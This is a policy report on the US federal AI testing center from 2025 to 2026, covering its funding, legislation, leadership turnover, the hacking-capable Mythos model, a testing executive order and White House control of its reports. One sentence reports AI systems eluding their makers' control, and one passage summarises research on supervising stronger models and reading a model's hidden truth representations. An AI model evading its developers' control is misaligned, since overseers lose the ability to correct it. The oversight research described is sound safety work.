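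In the Action Plan, the White House also told agencies to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers and named the center as one of the places that needed them. A center devoted mainly to promoting American products would have had more use for trade lawyers and economists. Lutnick therefore seems to have changed whom the office was meant to help more than what its technical staff did each day.

That change was less abrupt than it looks from the date, since the institute had already moved toward national security under Biden. As in the consortium, researchers on misinformation and bias lost more of their subjects than catastrophic-risk experts did. For the experts, losing the word "safety" from the institute's name mattered more than losing subjects, because the word had been a sign to other governments and potential recruits that the United States regarded safety as a public responsibility.

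### Why Lutnick needed nobody's permission

No law names the institute or describes its duties, so it depended on the goodwill of each commerce secretary. Raimondo had created it under powers that the Commerce Department and NIST already had, and Lutnick used the same powers to change it. NIST itself has more protection because Congress gave it its present name by statute, which a commerce secretary could not change alone.

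Congress could have limited Lutnick's choices through the budget, but its instructions on the center have been very loose. Spending laws come with an explanatory statement that gives agencies more detailed instructions for using the money. Agencies usually follow these statements, although they generally lack the force of law. In the statement for fiscal year 2026, lawmakers told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to the tracking service Federal Budget IQ. The center may receive "up to" $10 million. Because that figure is a maximum, NIST could spend much less on the center and still follow the instruction.

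The statement uses the center's new name. Lawmakers thus accepted Lutnick's change about seven months later without ever voting on it separately.

### The budget

The $10 million limit equals the amount Chuck Schumer announced in March 2024 to set up the institute. In the meantime, models had improved greatly and the office had taken on the study of Chinese AI. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing, laboratory work or outside experts.

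Britain put much more money into the same kind of work. In April 2023 its government announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for the taskforce that later became the UK institute. The comparison is inexact because this was startup funding rather than an annual budget, but even spread over five years it would have provided about $25 million a year, two and a half times the American limit.

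The center also depends on the rest of NIST, since it borrows expertise from the agency's other laboratories. For fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration asked for $325 million less for NIST than in 2025, according to MeriTalk, and complained that NIST grants had paid for teaching materials promoting a "radical climate agenda". It requested 13.2 percent less for the Commerce Department overall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. But MacKenzie noted that the administration proposed to maintain funding for AI research.

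Congress rejected the cuts to NIST. A House subcommittee first voted to give it $1.28 billion, nearly $123 million more than the year before. The final agreement in January 2026 was for about $1.85 billion, including $1.25 billion for research, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee. The center could receive at most about half of one percent of NIST's budget.

Twenty-six organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee in April 2026, asking them to increase the amounts for fiscal 2027 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They included FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which are both concerned with catastrophic risk, and Workday, a business software company. The signers wrote about American competitiveness and the center's usefulness for the AI Action Plan and hardly mentioned catastrophe, which suggests that they had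 learned which arguments this Congress and administration would listen to. They described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center, which made it sound more secure than it was.

For fiscal 2027, the administration again asked for large cuts at NIST. It appears to have requested nothing for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers, based on figures from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The House bill restored the program's $175 million and provided $725 million for NIST research, excluding local projects requested by individual members. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026).

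### The bills to make the center permanent

Lawmakers tried to establish the institute in law while Biden was still president. In April 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, two from each party, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July. In September, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to create a similar center under a different name. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. If either had, Lutnick would have needed new legislation to change the office's name or remove its statutory duties.

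The same four senators tried again on February 26, 2026, with the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte introduced the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18. His original cosponsors were Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee. The table uses the House text from before the committee amended it.

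| Subject | Senate bill | House bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Main purpose | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI | Measure risks from AI, including risks to national and economic security |
| Access to models | Public or volunteered information | Voluntary agreements covering classified and unclassified tests |
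| Weapons | Study safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Test advanced models for risks in the same four areas |
| Companies' secrets | Only the company and the center may see what the company calls confidential | No publication without consent, and no government may use the information to regulate the company |
| Enforcement powers | None added | None added |

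The Senate bill gives the center 17 functions, many of which have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as watermarking AI-generated content, fighting fraud and keeping a list of occupations that need more trained workers. The center would also have to consult a consortium of outside organizations at least every three months. Another section covers "certifications and audits of temporary fellows", the kind of staff Ted Cruz asked about in 2024.

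The Senate bill's secrecy rule could hinder the work the center now does with the National Security Agency and other members of its testing taskforce, because it would keep a company's confidential material between the company and the center. NIST could share combined information with the details removed, but that might be useless to a specialist trying to judge whether a particular model can attack a power grid.

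The House bill is closer to what catastrophic-risk experts have asked for. It covers all the kinds of weapons in Biden's definition and does not limit the center to "demonstrable" risks. An annual report to Congress would have to discuss abilities that the director expects AI systems to "plausibly" have in the coming years. The director would also have a guaranteed place in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The center currently has no such legal rights.

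The bill also contains part of the safe harbor that Jeff Alstott had recommended to the Senate in 2023. If a company told the center about a dangerous ability, federal, state and local regulators could not use the disclosure against it. This should make companies more candid, but officials who learned of a serious danger this way would have to find separate evidence before they could regulate it. On the same day, the committee approved another bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would direct NIST to run a voluntary program for reporting AI failures and a national database of them.

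The consent rule may affect publication too. The director could publish any evaluation, but could include information supplied by a developer only with that developer's consent. For an unreleased American model, that information could be much of what makes the results worth reading. The center would not have this problem with a Chinese model that anyone can download. Most of its published evaluations already concern Chinese models, and the law could make that imbalance permanent.

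The main section of Obernolte's 2026 bill is still headed "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", the name of his 2024 bill. But the 2024 bill's official title referred to evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, while the 2026 title refers only to evaluating them. The word "safety" had become a liability in Congress as well as at the Commerce Department, even among people who wanted the office to survive.

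The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. Several amendments passed without a recorded vote, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, a subject that had disappeared from the center's published tests. Foushee added research on interpretability but withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for AI agents.

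Funding was the main unsettled question. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. An authorization sets an amount that Congress may later provide, so the center would still have to compete for the money every year. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Babin thought the right amount might be higher than the amendments proposed, but he did not want to endanger the bill's "future progress".

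Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's limit on hiring. The bill lets the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president. That is still far below what a leading AI company can offer, but the exemption would let the center hire people much faster.

The House bill would establish the center in law for only five years. It would also allow the commerce secretary to study moving the center out of NIST or making it a separate agency within the department. While the law was in force, no secretary could change the center's name.

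Some lawmakers want to go further. The U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a broad April bill by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, opens with a section on the center. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would override many state AI laws. The draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and to hire independent auditors certified by the center.

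Certifying auditors would be a large change for an office inside NIST. The center would still not regulate developers directly, but it would decide who was qualified to audit them, and a company could not refuse an audit. This is closer to the independent assessments Alstott had proposed than anything in Biden's order. It would also give companies a reason to lobby the center, which they have had little need to do while everything it offers is voluntary.

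The narrower House bill has not advanced since the committee vote. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracking page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after June 25. If both houses do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

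## White House control over the center's directors and reports

No law specifies who may direct the center or how long a director serves, so whoever can hire and fire the director has a good deal of control over the office. Formally, the commerce secretary has that power, but in April 2026 the White House seems to have taken the decision away from the secretary, Howard Lutnick.

### Collin Burns's four days

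The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. He started work on Monday, April 20, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous Washington Post sources quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, the White House acted after realizing he had worked there.

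The department's account appeared in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason.

These accounts may be consistent on the timing, since most people are still onboarding in their first week, but they differ on who made the decision. The Post's version is more convincing because it explains why the department would drop a director it had just hired. It also fits the Daily Signal's original article, which implied that Burns had already joined the center by saying he would leave it, though the Daily Signal later changed that wording. But the Post's sources were anonymous, and no White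 House official appears to have confirmed the motive in public. It is also hard to believe that nobody knew about Burns's work at Anthropic, because his LinkedIn profile listed him there from December 2024, so it is more likely that someone senior found out late.

Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration at the time. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". But the administration wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 17, three days before Burns started, White House officials met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The National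 Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly already using Mythos.

Burns was a catastrophic-risk expert, and his research was close to Paul Christiano's. At Berkeley he was the lead author of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which looked for internal representations of truth in a model, regardless of the model's output. The method runs the model on a yes-or-no question paired with each possible answer, then searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives the two answers opposite truth values, since one should be true and the other false. It doesn't require anyone to supply the correct answers, so in principle it could work on questions that people cannot answer.

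At OpenAI, Burns led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a test of whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. He and his colleagues used a small, weak model in place of the human supervisors and trained a much stronger model on its answers, including its mistakes. The strong model usually did better than the weak one, but worse than it did when trained on correct answers. This bears on a question Christiano had left open, whether a model that learns to be honest on easy questions will also be honest on hard ones.

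Burns's tie to his last employer was still a fair concern. He would have overseen tests of its models and its competitors' models, and Senator Ted Cruz had raised similar worries about Biden officials from OpenAI and DeepMind. The usual remedy is to keep an official out of decisions about a former employer, but in April 2026 that would have kept the center's director from working on Mythos, its most urgent case.

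### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. He came to the center after nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. None of these jobs centered on catastrophic risk from AI, but they had given him long experience in defense research. A Commerce Department spokesman praised his "scientific leadership".

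The center signed testing agreements with three more companies within weeks of Fall's arrival, but he resigned in July, after three months. The department confirmed his resignation to the news site Axios for its *Scoop*, and an official said that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had not mentioned this, describing Fall only as "the next Director". If his appointment was temporary, the center had in effect been without a long-term director since the department dropped Burns.

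Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, also became acting head of the center. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and had held the NIST post since June 30. The Commerce Department said it expected to announce a new director for the center "in the coming weeks". More than three months later, on November 8, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

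A part-time acting director can't easily resist instructions from superiors. Raman also had to run the rest of NIST, and the center is a very small part of it.

### Why testing mattered again

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The company said the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. A zero-day flaw is one the software's maker does not know about and so has had no time to fix. Mythos could also combine several flaws into one attack, which matters because a single flaw often gives an intruder only partial access to a system.

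The same ability is useful for defense, since a company can run such a model on its own software and fix the flaws it finds. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on who gets it first. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to only about 40 organizations at first, under Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon released a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, also only to selected users.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about what Mythos could do, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, who ran the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott of RAND had pressed for licensing in 2023, but Biden had not required it.

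Technology companies objected, as did others in the White House, and the idea went no further. The administration planned to have Trump sign a milder order on May 21, at a ceremony with company chief executives, but called it off at the last minute. A leaked draft had suggested that the government get access to new models for 90 days. In the order Trump signed on June 2, the period was 30 days.

### Executive Order 14409

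The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), begins by criticizing "overly burdensome regulation". Much of it concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure from hackers. Section 3, on testing, gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up two things.

One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The order does not define the term further.

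The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The access period therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be well before the public one. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos, the government could have had the model in March, before the 40 organizations got it in April and the public got a version with more safeguards in June.

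The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. They must consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The order does not mention the center, although the center had been testing models before release since 2024. By October the center had some role in the resulting framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

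| Subject | Biden's order, section 4.2 | Trump's order, section 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for biology models | Those that the NSA's director judges good enough at hacking |
| What the government receives | Information about training, security and test results | The model itself |
| When | From the planning of a model onward | Up to 30 days before the first limited release |
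| Large computing clusters | Owners report them | Nothing |
| Main dangers | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Hacking |
| Lead | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Power to hold back a release | None | None |

Trump's order is better than Biden's in one way, because it relies on tests of what a model can do, which are a much better guide to danger than Biden's crude measure, the amount of computation used in training. But someone has to run the test before anyone knows whether the order covers the model, and the government can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates. Biden's threshold needed no test, so a company could not avoid the reporting duty by staying quiet about what its model could do.

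The Congressional Research Service said a dangerous model could also be missed if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. Because of the focus on hacking, a model that could help someone start a pandemic but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The center could still test such a model under its own agreements.

CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because the main American developers had already agreed to let the center test their models. It also criticized the order for having the Treasury run a new clearinghouse for software flaws while only consulting the departments with most of the government's cybersecurity experts. And CSIS saw the role of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as a sign that politics would matter more than expertise in deciding which models to cover. That last criticism is a little overstated, because the order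 has agencies consult Wiles through Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and leaves the decision to the head of the NSA.

### Export controls on Anthropic

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license for releasing AI models. Later that month Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to the takedown of two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the controls as effectively creating a licensing regime that could extend to other companies. The controls did not contradict the order, because the clause applies only to section 3 and the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

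For years, none of the powers the government had used could stop a model's release. After the June 2026 episode, developers taking the center's voluntary tests had to consider that a bad result might reach someone at the Commerce Department who could act on it. That could make companies more careful, but also less willing to show the center their models' worst behavior.

The center's technical staff were also far removed from the decisions. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for testing. Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with other governments on the sidelines of the G7 summit, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. In *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, Schwartz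 blamed staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views for upending the administration's plans to leave AI alone.

### The halt on publication

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the article. The center could continue testing and share its findings with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order had given a new group the work the center was already doing.

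The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed evaluation can help such people by showing which model is worth using or stealing, and it may reveal how testers got past the model's safeguards. A foreign government could also learn from it what American testers know how to look for and what they miss.

Republican Senator Ted Budd accepted much of this. In his June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, Budd wrote that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign theft and sabotage were real dangers. He thought the NSA and the center should work together. He asked for the center's research to be published "to the extent possible", which would allow officials to withhold sensitive parts. He sent copies of the letter to Lutnick, Bessent,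 Wiles and the NSA's director, and his office publicized it four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In a post on X shared by Marcus (2026), Janet Egan agreed that national security agencies had to be involved. But she argued that hiding the evaluations "doesn't make the field more secure" and would leave fewer people checking the science. Outside checks matter because testing methods are still immature. In 2024, the same version of Claude scored differently in two government reports written about a month apart, and outsiders could notice the difference only because both reports were public.

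Budd's compromise is practical. In 2024 the British institute published its hacking results but withheld its findings on biology. A summary score, without the prompts and methods, would help most attackers very little. Publication also helps keep the government honest, because a company whose model did badly has good reason to want the result kept quiet, and officials may have their own reasons to agree.

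Despite the halt, the center's reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. This exception is consistent with the security argument, since the government gains little by keeping its results secret when anyone can test a model whose weights are public. But the partial halt also left the public with reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models and almost nothing on American ones.

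In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That seems accurate for evaluations of new American models, but it is too broad if "research" includes guidance, because NIST published the center's draft on uplift studies later that month.

### The second renaming

At a White House lunch with technology executives on September 29, 2026, Trump said the government would officially rename AI "superintelligence". At a separate event, he called it "extreme intelligence" and "superior intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). He had not yet signed the document making the change. It became a September executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", so he must have signed it on September 29 or 30.

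By September 30, NIST had already retitled its main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). The date the center became CAISSI is not public, but Reuters was using the name by October 12, so the change probably came in the two weeks after Trump's announcement. Unlike the renaming of June 2025, it brought no new mission.

The term "superintelligence" has an awkward history for an administration that wants to promote the technology. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis explains that it normally means machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field. Some of the people who use the term most expect such machines to kill everyone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect enormous prosperity. Experts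 told Terrill that the term was more aspirational than accurate for existing systems.

The government removed "safety" from the center's name in 2025 and in 2026 added "super intelligence," the catastrophic-risk experts' own term for what they feared. We can't infer much about the testing from either change. The second creates a practical problem, though, because officials who call every current system "super intelligence" have no word left for the much more capable systems that worried the experts.

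### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name the officials. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

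According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been in April, the month the White House reportedly removed Burns. If the official is right, the October plan made an existing arrangement more visible. The invitation would also help explain how Cairncross came to give the center instructions about publication in June.

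The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so it is unclear whether the three officials ever moved, or whether the informal arrangement replaced the plan. An informal reporting line is easy to set up because it needs no order or public notice, but this also makes it hard for Congress to examine.

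The Super Intelligence Force is a separate body that Trump announced on October 4, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. It is not known how the center's staff should divide their attention between Clayton's group and the two White House officials.

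Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such posts. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

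The center was never very independent. Gina Raimondo created it without asking Congress, and Lutnick used its results to announce that American AI was dominant. But it had some distance from the White House, since its staff worked in a science agency with a long tradition of publishing its measurements. A White House adviser who reads a finding before anyone else can delay it or ask for a softer version without changing any numbers. No such case is known, but one would be hard to detect because so little is published.

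The argument for more influence is also reasonable. In June, Lutnick and Bessent handled the government's most important decisions about Mythos while the center's director was holding technical meetings. A test result is of little use if nobody with power sees it in time, and moving closer to the White House could fix that. The move is less likely to bring in money, because Congress sets the center's budget and the administration had asked for large cuts at NIST two years in a row. The center already had supporters in Congress and outside it. OpenAI and City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, had both called for a stronger center.

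### Concern about catastrophe without the experts?

By the summer of 2026, senior officials were worried about some of the dangers that catastrophic-risk experts had described in 2023. Trump's order dealt with the automatic discovery and use of software flaws, one of the three examples in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Concern about biological weapons was reportedly part of the reason for the halt on publication. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the White House later said he had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers. The administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep to their pact.

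Mythos seems to have persuaded officials after years of testimony had failed to. Bankers and generals could see what it did to software they depended on, and they didn't need a theory of how AI might develop to find that alarming. In April, there was no similar demonstration of the experts' more speculative fears.

Most of the people in charge were new to catastrophic risk. Burns was the only expert in the field chosen to lead the center under Trump, and he held the job for four days. Fall and Raman came from science administration and engineering, and none of the publicly named members of Clayton's group had built a career on catastrophic risk. Technical staff were also leaving the White House. Sriram Krishnan, one of the main authors of Trump's AI policy, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were preparing to leave in June.

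But the experts remained involved in the work. In March the center still had agreements with METR, RAND and SecureBio, and used testing methods that Christiano and his colleagues had helped introduce. Anthropic, which employs many people with the same concerns, had decided to hold Mythos back before the government had any framework for such decisions. The experts' ideas therefore reached officials mainly through companies and contractors, which could supply tests and warnings but could not decide what the government did with them.

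The absence of catastrophic-risk experts from senior posts probably matters least for hacking, because the NSA and CISA have plenty of specialists in that field. It matters more for loss of control, which is harder to test and which few people in government have studied.

Trump did create one new route into government for outside experts, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, through a national security memorandum he signed on June 5, according to *Trump signs order accelerating AI in defense* (2026). The memorandum also requires national security agencies to use AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and alignment researchers could help achieve all of these qualities. However, the memorandum's main purpose is to get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the administration does not appear to have published a list of the reserve's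 members.
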